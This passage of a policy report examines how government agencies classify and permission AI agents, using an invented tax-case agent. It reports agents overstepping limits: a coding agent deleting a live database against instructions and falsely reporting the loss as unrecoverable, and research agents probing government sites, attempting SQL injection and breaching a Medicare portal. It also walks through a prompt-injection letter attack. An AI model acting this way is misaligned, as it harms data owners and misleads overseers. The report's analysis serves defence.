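OPM argues that if an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the logic and then adopts the AI's work, the official's review justifies the decision, not the AI output. OPM calls this test "functional, not formal", so a signature is not enough. If officials in practice approve the AI's output without looking at the underlying record, the agency must treat the use as high-impact. The same applies if an official's reasons for rejecting a candidate merely restate the AI's.

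This is a sensible test of responsibility. A manager who reads a candidate's whole application and would have reached the same decision without the summary can fairly claim the decision as their own. Labelling every spelling correction in a job advertisement as high-impact would also waste reviewers' time. Uses outside the high-impact category must still comply with privacy law, disability law and veterans' preference rules.

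Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to how OPM decides which tools count as high-impact. He told Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, that a tool can have "a really significant impact on an outcome" and still fall outside the category. The example he found most striking was AI that summarises and assesses individual applicants. He said agencies' recent AI inventories also often treat a tool as low-impact if it doesn't directly make the decision.

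The test also depends on facts the agency may not have. An agency learns whether officials review the record independently by testing and monitoring, but it classifies the use first, and the classification determines whether OMB's testing and monitoring practices apply. An agency can therefore avoid the practices by describing a careful review that doesn't happen. OPM partly addresses this for résumé screening by making sampling and quality checks a condition, and its model form says the agency will revisit the determination if an audit shows that the review isn't working as described. Trial operation is the stage for testing whether such reviews work in practice.

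OPM's reasoning is also weaker for an agent than for a résumé tool. A job application is a fixed set of documents, so the official can open all of it. The tax agent, however, chooses which records to fetch from five tables. An employee who sees only those records may review them carefully and still miss an earlier letter that explains the case. To apply OPM's test to Version A, the agency would have to give employees their own access to the tables and enough time to use it.

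The agency could test whether the summaries change decisions. For example, it could give the same 500 cases to two groups of employees, one with the summaries and one with only the original records. It would also need a third group without summaries to measure how often employees disagree when they read the same records.

### How the IRS has applied the rules

The IRS has agreed to the rules but has been slow to carry them out. In September 2026, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found that only one of five AI uses had documents describing how staff had tested the data, according to *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026). Without those documents, an independent reviewer can't assess the tests. The finding doesn't prove that the IRS deployed untested AI, because managers said staff had done the checks and five cases are a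 small sample.

The IRS also had not assessed the risks of some of its hundreds of AI uses (Cohn, 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*). It told TIGTA that it would complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses "as of November 2026", seven months after OMB's deadline. Under M-25-21, a deployed high-impact use without an assessment should have stopped in April unless it had a waiver or qualified as a pilot. Bracken does not report that the IRS suspended any of these uses.

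Staffing is part of the explanation. GAO found that the IRS team that oversees AI lost more than three-quarters of its staff and contractors in 2025. In March of that year, the IRS suspended central reviews of AI uses and left oversight to the business units that used the tools. It restored independent expert review in February 2026, but only for high-impact uses.

The IRS's AI inventory is also a weak point, because an agency can't classify a tool it hasn't listed. In June 2025, 62 of the 126 entries had at least one quality problem, and more than a quarter didn't state the expected benefit. The inventory also omitted several tools that criminal investigators used to gather online information about suspects, although OMB presumes many law-enforcement uses to be high-impact. The officials responsible said the earlier instructions were unclear about commercial tools, and they planned to add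 seven entries. The IRS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations.

A low count of high-impact uses doesn't by itself suggest that an agency is evading the rules. FedScoop reports that the IRS has at least 16 AI uses involving information technology, and that the Treasury rates one of them as high-impact. That count could well be right, since a tool that helps programmers translate old code doesn't make decisions about taxpayers. The uses that need a second look are those in which AI prepares cases about people.

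### What vendors must hand over

An agency that buys a language model must also follow memorandum M-26-04, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It implements President Trump's order on "woke AI", which requires models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It applies to any language model an agency procures, however the agency uses it, and expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. In each solicitation the agency must request four things:

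- the acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way to report outputs that break the two principles

The card is the only one of the four likely to contain evidence about how the model behaves. FedRAMP no longer asks for such cards, so M-26-04 brings them back at the purchasing stage. But the developer chooses which tests to include, so a card might report the model's mathematics scores but not how often it obeys instructions hidden in a document.

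Agencies may ask for more, including results of tests for political bias, honesty and accuracy. OMB tells them to keep such requests directly relevant to the two principles. OMB's list does not cover whether a model uses tools properly or stays within its permissions.

A determined official could still use M-26-04 to get useful information from vendors. Truthfulness includes acknowledging uncertainty when information is incomplete, so an agency could reasonably ask a vendor how often its model leaves important facts out of a summary. OMB also lets agencies use the disclosures more broadly when comparing bids, if the solicitation says so. The tax agency could announce that it will give credit for published results on prompt injection, which would give vendors a commercial reason to include them.

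Under IRS policy, project teams should write contracts that require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features or components. FedRAMP, by contrast, usually lets vendors report a new model after adding it.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's equivalent category is "high-risk" AI. It includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them. It also includes systems that help examine asylum, visa and residence applications. Some law-enforcement systems are also high-risk, such as those that evaluate the reliability of evidence.

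The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, usually the developer, and the organisation that uses the system. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, test it, build in logging and human oversight, and register it in an EU database. A public authority must register its use too. Before the first use, it must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, which identifies the people affected, the likely harms, the arrangements for human oversight and what the authority will do if something goes wrong. The authority sends the results to a regulator, whereas an American agency's assessment can stay within the department that wrote it. Registrations for migration and law enforcement go into a section of the database that the public can't see.

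An authority that connects a general-purpose model to its benefits database may itself become the provider, because it has given the model a high-risk purpose. It would then take on the provider's heavier duties.

The Act has its own version of the "principal basis" problem. A system on the high-risk list is exempt if it doesn't materially influence decisions, for instance because it performs only a "preparatory task". An agent that sorts and indexes a benefit claimant's papers might qualify. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate traits such as their finances, reliability or behaviour. An agent that noted whether a claimant's story seemed credible would probably lose the exemption, even if a person made every decision.

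The tax agent might fall outside the high-risk category. The Act's introductory text says that AI used in tax authorities' administrative proceedings doesn't count as high-risk law enforcement, and an ordinary tax refund isn't a public assistance benefit. Version B could therefore be high-impact under the US rules but not high-risk under the Act, although the data-protection rules would still apply.

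Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses described here. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

### Canada's scoring system

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers technology that "assists or replaces" the judgement of a human decision-maker, so much of the argument about Version A does not arise under it. The directive would normally apply to a tool that writes summaries to help a caseworker decide.

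The directive adjusts the safeguards to the risk. Before a department puts a system into use, it completes an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The score places the system in one of four levels, and the department publishes the result. Higher levels bring stricter requirements for peer review, training and explanations to the people affected. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision.

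Questionnaires also have weaknesses. If a department earns at least 80 percent of the available points for reducing risk, the tool cuts the system's risk score by 15 percent. A system with a raw score of 55 out of 100 would fall from Level III to Level II, where it may make decisions without a person. A department could therefore avoid the requirement for a human decision by promising enough other safeguards, even if those safeguards did not work.

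## Setting an agent's permissions

After an agency approves a use of AI, the agent still needs an account on the database, and someone has to decide what that account may open and change. The guiding rule is least privilege, which means giving the account no more access than the task requires. This rule is hard to apply to an AI agent because the agency doesn't know in advance every step the agent will take.

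### How a database decides whether to answer

When a request arrives, the database software first identifies the account that sent it. It then authenticates the account by checking proof such as a password or a cryptographic key. Finally, it applies its authorization rules, which set out what the account may do. This authorization applies to a single request and is separate from the authorization to operate.

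Role-based rules attach permissions to a job. For example, any fraud caseworker may read returns and correspondence. These rules are easy to set up, and an auditor can check them by reading a short list, but they are broad. If a tax agency holds records on 150 million taxpayers, a caseworker with 60 open cases can read every taxpayer's file.

Attribute-based rules depend on facts about the request. A rule might allow a query only if the taxpayer has an open case assigned to the caseworker making the request, so a caseworker with 60 such cases could open 60 files. These rules work properly only if the recorded facts are correct. If a manager reassigns a case by email and nobody updates the case system, the new caseworker can't open the file. Anyone who can edit the assignments can also widen their own access.

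An overly broad role is more dangerous when given to an agent than to a person, who works slowly and can be fired for snooping. Two NIST identity specialists warn in *Back to the Future* that agents with broad access may use unexpected tools or data and could delete entire datasets. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists an attribute-based standard as suitable for agents, partly because it can update its rules as events happen. The paper leaves open how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need.

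### Whose account should the agent use?

The quickest way to connect an agent is to give it an employee's login. The agent can then reach everything the employee can, which may include email and old files unrelated to the case. The agent's queries also appear in the log under the employee's name. According to NIST, sharing credentials leaves gaps in accountability, but people have quickly made a habit of giving theirs to agents.

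Giving the agent a single service account makes the log clearer, but that account needs access to the files for every case any caseworker might bring. Caseworkers can therefore use the agent to open files they are not authorized to view.

NIST's specialists favour a separate identity for each agent, bound to the person or system that operates it. The agent works with delegated authority, meaning permission that the employee passes on for a particular task. The database can then allow only what falls within all the relevant limits:

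permitted access = agent's limits ∩ caseworker's rights ∩ current case

The agent's permissions are the overlap (∩) of the caseworker's access, the agent's limits and the current case. Suppose the caseworker can open 60 files and the agent's limits allow it to read five tables for any taxpayer. While working on one case, the agent can read only those five tables for that one taxpayer. The log records both the caseworker's name and the agent's, so an investigator can tell which of them ran a query. This arrangement also suits the Privacy Act, because it links each file the agent opens to an employee who needs it.

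The delegation is usually a token, a digital permit that states what its holder may do. Many tokens work for anyone who holds them, and people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. If a token expires after 15 minutes, a thief who finds it in last week's log cannot use it. Software can also tie a token to a secret key, so that a stolen copy is useless without the key. NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens in September. With short lifetimes, however, a token may expire before a slow case is finished, and if the service that issues tokens fails, every agent stops.

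Some agents can start other agents, known as sub-agents, to do part of a task. If each sub-agent receives a copy of the main agent's token, a fault in any of them puts all of the main agent's permissions at risk. Narrowing the permissions at each step is safer. For instance, a sub-agent that reads a taxpayer's enclosures needs access to the enclosures but not to the database. Standards for passing narrower permissions down a chain are still in development. The white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* concludes that today's frameworks can handle simple agents, but that delegating authority to highly autonomous ones raises harder long-term questions. The tax agency can avoid most of those questions by blocking its agent from starting any sub-agent that isn't part of the approved design.

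### How a letter can redirect an agent

Prompt injection requires no stolen password. It could happen as follows if the tax agent used a service account that covered every taxpayer.

1. Someone writes to the tax agency to explain a change of address. The letter also contains a paragraph aimed at software, asking it to put another taxpayer's details in the reply.

2. The agent's software adds the text of the letter to the model's context, alongside the agency's instructions.

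3. The model generates its next step from all of this text. Conventional software can keep commands apart from data, but agents blur that separation, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, explained to NIST on behalf of the search company Perplexity. The model may therefore treat the paragraph as part of its task.

4. The model writes a tool call for the other taxpayer's file.

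5. The agent's software attaches the service account's credential. The database identifies the account, authenticates it, confirms that it may read any taxpayer's file and returns the record.

6. The details go into a draft reply. If no employee notices, the agency posts them to the author of the letter.

The database worked correctly in the fifth step, since the credential was genuine and current and the account had permission to read the file. A longer password or a shorter-lived token would not have stopped the attack, which relies on the agent's credential being valid. The database had no rule about who had prompted the request.

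Security specialists call this a confused deputy problem, where a program with a lot of authority uses it on behalf of someone who has less. Whoever wrote the letter couldn't query the tax database, but the agent could. The same problem can arise through an agent's tools. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies, gives the example of a procurement agent with broad access to an organisation's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

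Limiting the tax agent to the current case would have stopped the attack at the fifth step, since the other taxpayer has no connection with it. A letter could still influence what the agent writes about the letter's author, for example by getting the agent to report that all the documents are in order. Software can filter incoming text for suspicious instructions, but the six agencies expect such controls only to "partially mitigate" the risk. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, told NIST that an agent can't reliably tell injected instructions from a tool's legitimate output.

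#### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

An outsider can use an agent to steal records when the agent can access private data, reads text that outsiders can write, and can send information out. If outsiders cannot write anything the agent reads, it may still leak records through its own errors, but an attacker will find it much harder to direct the agent. If the agent cannot send information out, an attacker may still corrupt its work but cannot collect the records.

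Version A of the tax agent has to read both the letter and the tax records to compare them, so the agency should give it no outward channel. This takes more than switching off email. A draft reply is an outward channel if staff send it without reading it. A summary that contains a link to an online image is also one if the caseworker's screen loads the image automatically, because the link can carry data to whoever runs the website. Anthropic gives the example of an agent without email access that relays a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. An assessor should therefore trace every place the agent's output can go.

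### Defences that do not depend on the model

Several defences work even if the model follows an attacker's instructions perfectly. Each of them costs the agency something.

The agency can replace free-form database queries with a short menu of fixed ones, such as "get the address history for this case". Other software fills in the taxpayer's number, so the model can't substitute a different one. But the agent then can't run a query that nobody anticipated. For example, a letter might suggest that several claims share a bank account, and the agent would have no query that could confirm it.

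Limits on which rows and fields an agent can access should be enforced in the database, since an instruction to stay within one file doesn't prevent the agent from opening others. These limits sometimes hide evidence that would help an honest filer. If a woman's earlier address appears only on a joint return filed under her former husband's number, an agent limited to her own file won't find it, and an employee has to look for it.

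A rate limit caps the number of requests an account can make in a given time. It slows a leak, which gives somebody a chance to notice it. But it also prevents the agent from speeding up to clear a backlog, such as when three days' worth of letters arrive at once.

An agency can also separate the part of the system that reads untrusted text from the part that acts. One model, which has no tools, reads the letter and fills in a form with a few permitted answers, such as whether the taxpayer claims to have moved, the date of the move and the types of document enclosed. A second model has the tools and sees only the form. A hidden instruction to open somebody else's file never reaches the second model, because the form has no space for it. The letter can still cause a false answer on the form, and the form leaves out any circumstance it has no box for. A filer who spent the year in hospital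 might appear only as someone with no new address. To reduce this loss, the agency can send the first model's longer notes to the employee, as long as the second model never reads them.

An agent's changes to records should be reversible where possible. A hold on a payment that lapses after five working days does less harm than a permanent one, and a database that keeps the old value can restore it. But if staff are too busy to renew a hold, a fraudster's refund may go out. Reversing a hold also doesn't compensate a family that missed a rent payment in the meantime.

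Independent logs reduce the agent's usefulness the least. The database itself should log each request in a place the agent's account can't alter. The six agencies also recommend quarantining any request to delete logs until a person has approved it. An agency that uses these logs pays for storage and for staff to read them, and it usually learns of a problem only after the records have moved.

### Permissions for the two versions of the tax agent

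Combining these defences gives a possible set of permissions for the invented agent.

| Permission | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Its own, linked to the caseworker on the case | The same |
| Credential | Valid for one case and 15 minutes | The same, plus a single-use credential for each hold |
| Read access | Five fixed queries about the taxpayer in the current case | The same |
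| Write access | None; the employee saves the summary | Can place a hold on the current return if the filters have already flagged it |
| Blocked in the refund system | Everything | Lifting holds, releasing refunds and changing bank details |
| Outward channels | None | None |
| Sub-agents | None | One to read letters, without tools |
| Rate limit | 600 queries an hour | 600 queries and ten holds an hour |
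| Reversal | Not applicable | Holds lapse after five working days unless an employee renews them |
| Logs | The database writes them, and the agent can't edit them | The same, with the status of the refund before and after |

The most the agent could read in an hour is simple to calculate:

records exposed = queries per hour × records per query

Count one taxpayer's entry in one table as one record, and suppose the database answers a query in a tenth of a second. Without a rate limit, the agent could make 36,000 queries an hour. Its normal work is 100 cases an hour with five look-ups each, or 500 queries, so a limit of 600 leaves a small margin. The results for either version are:

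| Type of access | Records an hour, no rate limit | Records an hour, limit of 600 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form queries that return up to 1,000 records each | 36,000,000 | 600,000 |
| Fixed queries that return one record, for any taxpayer | 36,000 | 600 |
| Fixed queries, current cases only | 500 | 500 |

With free-form queries and no rate limit, the agent could copy a table covering all 150 million taxpayers in a little over four hours. With only a rate limit, it could still copy 600,000 records an hour, so an agency that limits the number of queries should also limit how much each one returns. Restricting the agent to currently assigned cases reduces exposure the most. The rate limit then makes no difference, because repeating a query only returns the same record, but it is still worth having in case the restriction fails.

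An unrestricted agent working at the same speed could place holds on all 200,000 of a year's flagged returns in under six hours. Restricting it to current cases reduces the maximum to 100 holds an hour, and the cap reduces it to ten. If the agent found a real fraud ring with 300 claims, it would need 30 working hours to place all the holds under the cap, so staff would have to place most of them by hand.

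### What six national cyber agencies advise

On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity, announced the guidance it wrote with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The six agencies divide the risks of agents into five categories.

| Risk | What can go wrong | A possible case at the tax agency |
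|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker takes over its identity | Its account covers every taxpayer |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure, for instance because software checks permissions only at the start | A case closes at noon, but the agent can still open the file at five |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, deceives people or follows an attacker | To shorten the queue, it leaves out documents that staff would need time to check |
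| Structural | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools | One agent misreads a date, and others rely on it |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action | The agency can't establish why a summary left out an employer's letter |

The agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a trusted registry. They say systems should refuse any agent that isn't in the registry and should check permissions at every request. They also want credentials to expire when a job is complete, and they would bar agents from changing their own privileges. The tax agent's permissions in the table are compatible with these recommendations.

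The agencies also say organisations should never give an agent "broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems". Version A would comply, since its access is narrow. But they add that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this rules out Version A too, because tax returns are sensitive however few the agent opens. CISA's announcement mentions only the advice on broad access.

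The advice isn't binding on agencies, and it is meant for a period when security practices, evaluation methods and standards are immature. It also discusses safeguards for high-impact actions, which suggests that some organisations are expected to go further. An official who connects an agent to tax files should still record why the agency is departing from the advice. Better testing might eventually justify a departure, but the advice describes current evaluation methods as too limited to reliably validate an agent's security.

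The agencies also suggest considering whether a simpler solution would work, such as eliminating low-value processes. This is relevant to the IRS, whose identity-theft filters selected more legitimate returns than fraudulent ones in 2024. More accurate filters would mean fewer letters for an agent to read.

### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products, is planning a project on agent identity. The project's concept paper, by Booth and colleagues, was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026. It proposes adapting existing standards for identifying agents, delegating authority to them and logging their actions. The project would cover agents inside an organisation, such as the tax agent, but not unknown agents from outside.

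The consultation drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST also ran a separate consultation on agent security in general. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found a consensus in the responses to that second consultation that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

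Since then NIST has mostly published advice. Its August blog post described bad habits such as shared logins and long-lived keys, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out design principles on 27 October. In mid-November, the web page for the NCCoE's project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the status as "Soliciting Comments." The center had released a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, but the demonstration was still only planned. An agency that connects an agent this winter therefore has usable standards for tokens and delegation, but no finished NIST example of how to combine them.

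Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government has no unified system for establishing an AI agent's identity across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). If a benefits agency's AI agent needed wage data from the IRS, the two agencies would probably have to agree on their own method of identifying the agent.

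### Do tight permissions make model testing secondary?

There is a good argument for putting most of the effort into permissions, because they apply to every version of a model, including one the vendor installed last week, and an assessor can verify them directly. Tests of a model cover only the situations the testers thought of. If Version A can do no more than read 500 records an hour and show them to employees entitled to see them, its behaviour seems much less important. This argument assumes that established security practice still works, a premise many specialists share. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports widespread agreement among respondents to NIST's general consultation that basic cybersecurity principles remain relevant to agents, although they need adapting.

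Anthropic replies that an agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions, being hacked or being misused. It describes an agent that has no access to the personnel system but works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage, all of which it is allowed to read. In the tax agency, Version A might combine a new surname, a new address and a change in dependants, and write in its summary that the taxpayer has left her husband. Limits on individual fields would not prevent this. Booth and colleagues raise the related problem of how to decide whether a user may see a result that an agent has combined from several sources.

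Anthropic argues that agents are useful because they can find ways to do a task that the user didn't spell out, and that much of the benefit disappears if a person has to approve every step. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in rules that leave them some discretion, but the salary example is still persuasive.

Permissions may also be less secure than they look. NIST's specialists warn that even an agent with strictly limited authorization may gain more access by exploiting a software vulnerability or finding an abandoned login that still works. How far an agency can rely on the limits therefore depends partly on whether the model tends to behave this way.

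Testing therefore matters more when a task requires more discretion. Version A may require very little discretion. If it opens the same five tables in every case, a conventional program could fetch them all and call the model once to write the summary. The model would then make no choices about the database, so a hidden instruction could corrupt only the summary. The agency could run both designs on 500 old cases. If the agent's summaries were no better, the agency should use the conventional program. If they were better because the agent decided which records to follow up, the agency would be relying on the model's judgement and would need to test that judgement.

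Setting Version B's permissions takes more judgement. At ten holds an hour, it could place up to 20,000 holds in a year of 250 eight-hour days. If 5 percent of them were wrong, 1,000 taxpayers would wait for money they were owed. Halving the cap would halve the number of correct holds as well as wrong ones, because a rate limit applies equally to both.

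## Recorded incidents and the checks they test

There is no well-documented public case of an AI agent misusing a sensitive government database after an agency formally authorized its access. The recorded incidents are related cases that fall into three groups. In the first, an organization gave an assistant or agent access to its data and a safeguard failed. In the second, staff copied records into an AI tool. In the third, from 2026, agents reached several government systems that nobody had invited them to use. These groups should be considered separately because an agency's own checks apply in full only when the agency decides to grant access.

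### Access that an organisation had granted

The clearest case of an agent causing damage through write access comes from outside government. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it could still alter the live database, and it deleted the contents. The database held entries on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. The agent then reported that nobody could undo the deletion, but Lemkin recovered the data with an ordinary rollback.

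The ban on changes existed only as an instruction to the model. Either an account without permission to delete or a separate copy of the database for development would have stopped the agent. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating development databases from live ones automatically. Staff who believed the agent's false report might have spent weeks rebuilding records they still had, so an agency should rely on backups and the database's own logs to find out what an agent did.

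Microsoft's Copilot Chat answers questions using an employee's work email and documents. An organisation can label an email confidential and set a rule that keeps Copilot from processing it. In February 2026, the technology news site BleepingComputer reported that a coding error had let Copilot summarise labelled emails in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders since late January. Microsoft was already rolling out a fix but did not say how many organisations the error affected. The BBC found a notice about the problem on a support page for National Health Service staff in England, and the health service said the error had not exposed patient information.

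Microsoft said nobody had seen anything they weren't already authorized to see. If so, the permissions on each mailbox worked, but a second filter, on the text that the model could process, failed. This still matters for a customer who had used the label to keep a document away from the model.

The invented tax agency would depend on a similar filter to mask bank numbers before they entered the model's context. If the filter ran in the vendor's software, an update could suddenly break it. The agency could put a fake taxpayer with a distinctive bank number in the database and check every day whether the number reached the model.

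### Staff who put records into AI tools

In March 2025 a contractor for the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority, an Australian state agency, uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT without the authority's approval. The spreadsheet had ten columns and more than 12,000 rows of information about people who had applied to a housing programme after the 2022 floods. When the authority disclosed the upload in October, it estimated that up to 3,000 people could be affected, and said that the data included names, addresses, contact details and some health information. It had no evidence that anyone had made the data public.

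The contractor presumably had a good reason to open the spreadsheet, but nothing effectively prevented staff from uploading files they could read to a website. Version A of the tax agent can read only current cases, at about 500 records an hour, so it would need 24 working hours to read as many rows as the contractor uploaded at once. The incident is an argument for giving staff an approved tool, because if an agency refuses every request for one, some employees will use whatever tool is in their browser.

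Approval can also be too loose. Politico reported in January 2026 that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in summer 2025. The documents were marked "for official use only" but not classified. Most staff at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, could not open ChatGPT, but Gottumukkala had obtained an exception. The uploads set off automated security alerts, and senior department officials reviewed whether the uploads had done any harm. The result isn't public. CISA said the use was short-term, limited and covered by the exception.

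The alerts worked, but an alert sent after an upload can't retrieve the file. The weak point was the exception, which gave one person access to a tool. A review of the particular use, which OMB now requires for AI, would have first established which documents the director wanted to process. The department already had an internal chatbot that kept its data on federal systems.

DOGE staff, whose access to agency records is the subject of the privacy lawsuits, used AI in their official work. The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that they had put Education Department data, including personal details of people who manage grants, into AI software in Microsoft's cloud.

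More is known about their work at the Department of Veterans Affairs, because ProPublica obtained the code. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, wrote a program that sent contracts to a language model and asked whether the department could do without them. The program made the same request for every contract, so it wasn't an agent. It sent only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, so the model often judged it without the pages that described the work. The model also misread prices, and valued roughly 1,100 contracts at $34 million each when some were worth a few thousand dollars.

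The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts as dispensable. ProPublica found that the department later cancelled at least two dozen of them, though it couldn't establish how many cancellations were due to the program. Lavingia acknowledged the errors and said nobody should act on the output without checking it. The department said its staff had reviewed the contracts.

A simple test, comparing the model's figures for 50 contracts with the department's payment system, would have caught the pricing error. No security control would have caught it, because the program had permission to read the contracts and no outsider was involved.

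### Agents that nobody at the agency had invited

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways. NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) names two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sites and data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI found the activity while reviewing what its agents had done with internet access during training and evaluation. The agencies had not granted the agents any access beyond what the public has.

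Most of the activity that OpenAI had reviewed by then was routine. The agents were answering research questions and went to government sites because these are authoritative sources of public information. At the SEC, OpenAI found no use of the agency's credentials, no access to accounts or non-public information, no changes to data or systems, and no sign of a compromise. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) reports the same denial. OpenAI also pointed out that notifying an organisation doesn't mean a security incident occurred.

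That detailed denial covers only the SEC, and less is public about the Census Bureau. *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge* (Elliott and Huo, 2026) reports that the agents gained access "in unauthorized ways" at the SEC and the Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau, and that both agencies say no private data was exposed. *OpenAI's AI agents reached the Census Bureau, SEC and Education Department* (Mark, 2026), a blog post based on New York Times reporting, adds that the agents got into Census data with login credentials they had found on the web. The account carried by NPR and CBS doesn't mention this.

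Even if the detail about credentials is right, it might be minor. The Census Bureau issues free keys for its public data service, and programmers sometimes leave such keys in published code. But the behaviour would be worrying in an agent with access to an agency's network, where an abandoned login may expose private information. NIST's identity specialists warned of this.

#### The Education Department site

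On the same day, Transluce, a non-profit research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website that publishes civil rights data about schools. On 17 June, agents sent the site more than 200,000 requests. At one point they tried a series of unusual values in a search field, then a basic SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in form input. The full account is in Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*.

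The agents' task seems to have been harmless. The requests match a question in a public Google benchmark for web research, about which of four southern states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students bullied over race. Cable and colleagues infer that no one told the agents to hack anything and that the agents' score depended on finding the answer. They link the traffic to OpenAI partly because more than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and nearly all of those fitted the benchmark question.

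Transluce told the department about the attempt on 25 September, 100 days after it happened. The department said it had found no evidence of any impact on its website or databases, so the site's handling of bad input seems to have worked. A rate limit might also have helped, because 200,000 requests would have taken about two weeks at the cap of 600 queries an hour proposed for the tax agent.

Cable and colleagues also found agents probing websites of the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and agencies in five states. Some of this probing broke the sites' stated rules of use but was not hacking. At Library and Archives Canada, 13 of 899 requests for old divorce records contained attempted attacks. The researchers don't confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI. They found no case of an agent reaching non-public information.

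#### The Medicare statistics portal

An Australian case from the same week in June went further. The agency Services Australia runs a website with statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages that the government released to parliament in November.

An internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body. Early on 19 June it turned to the Medicare site. According to the AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page, it got past repeated access blocks and found a way to make the server run its commands through the public interface, without an account or password. It read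 parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file.

OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said much the same when he announced the breach, but added "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

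The warning took a long time to reach anyone who could act on it:

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily sweep | 84 |
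| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability is real | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national security coordinators have been told | 92 |

An agency that relies on a developer to report misbehaviour could therefore wait almost three months to learn of it. Version A, working 250 days a year, would handle more than 45,000 cases in that time.

The Australian prime minister's department has since examined the response, including companies' reporting obligations, in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*.

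#### How far these cases apply to an authorized agent

These incidents are limited evidence about how the tax agent would behave. They involved research agents with open access to the internet, and at least one lacked normal safeguards. The tax agent would have only five fixed queries and no way to reach another website. Intrusions may also be extremely rare, since OpenAI's review covered "billions" of runs, according to Information Age. If one run in ten million ended in an attempted break-in (an invented figure), Version A, with 200,000 cases a year, would produce one about every 50 years.

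That calculation probably understates the risk, because in most runs an agent presumably finds what it needs without hitting a barrier. OpenAI has not published how often an agent that does hit one tries to get around it, which would be a more useful figure. A tightly restricted government agent would hit barriers all the time. For example, Version A would be refused whenever a taxpayer's earlier address was in a former husband's file.

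The two June cases are also relevant to the argument that tight permissions make a model's behaviour less important. In both, an agent with an ordinary research question attacked the site that held the answer. The Education Department's software blocked the attack, so the department lost nothing, regardless of what the agent was trying to do. Services Australia's software had a flaw, so only the agent's behaviour limited the damage. An agency can't be sure in advance whether its software has such a flaw.

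### Robodebt

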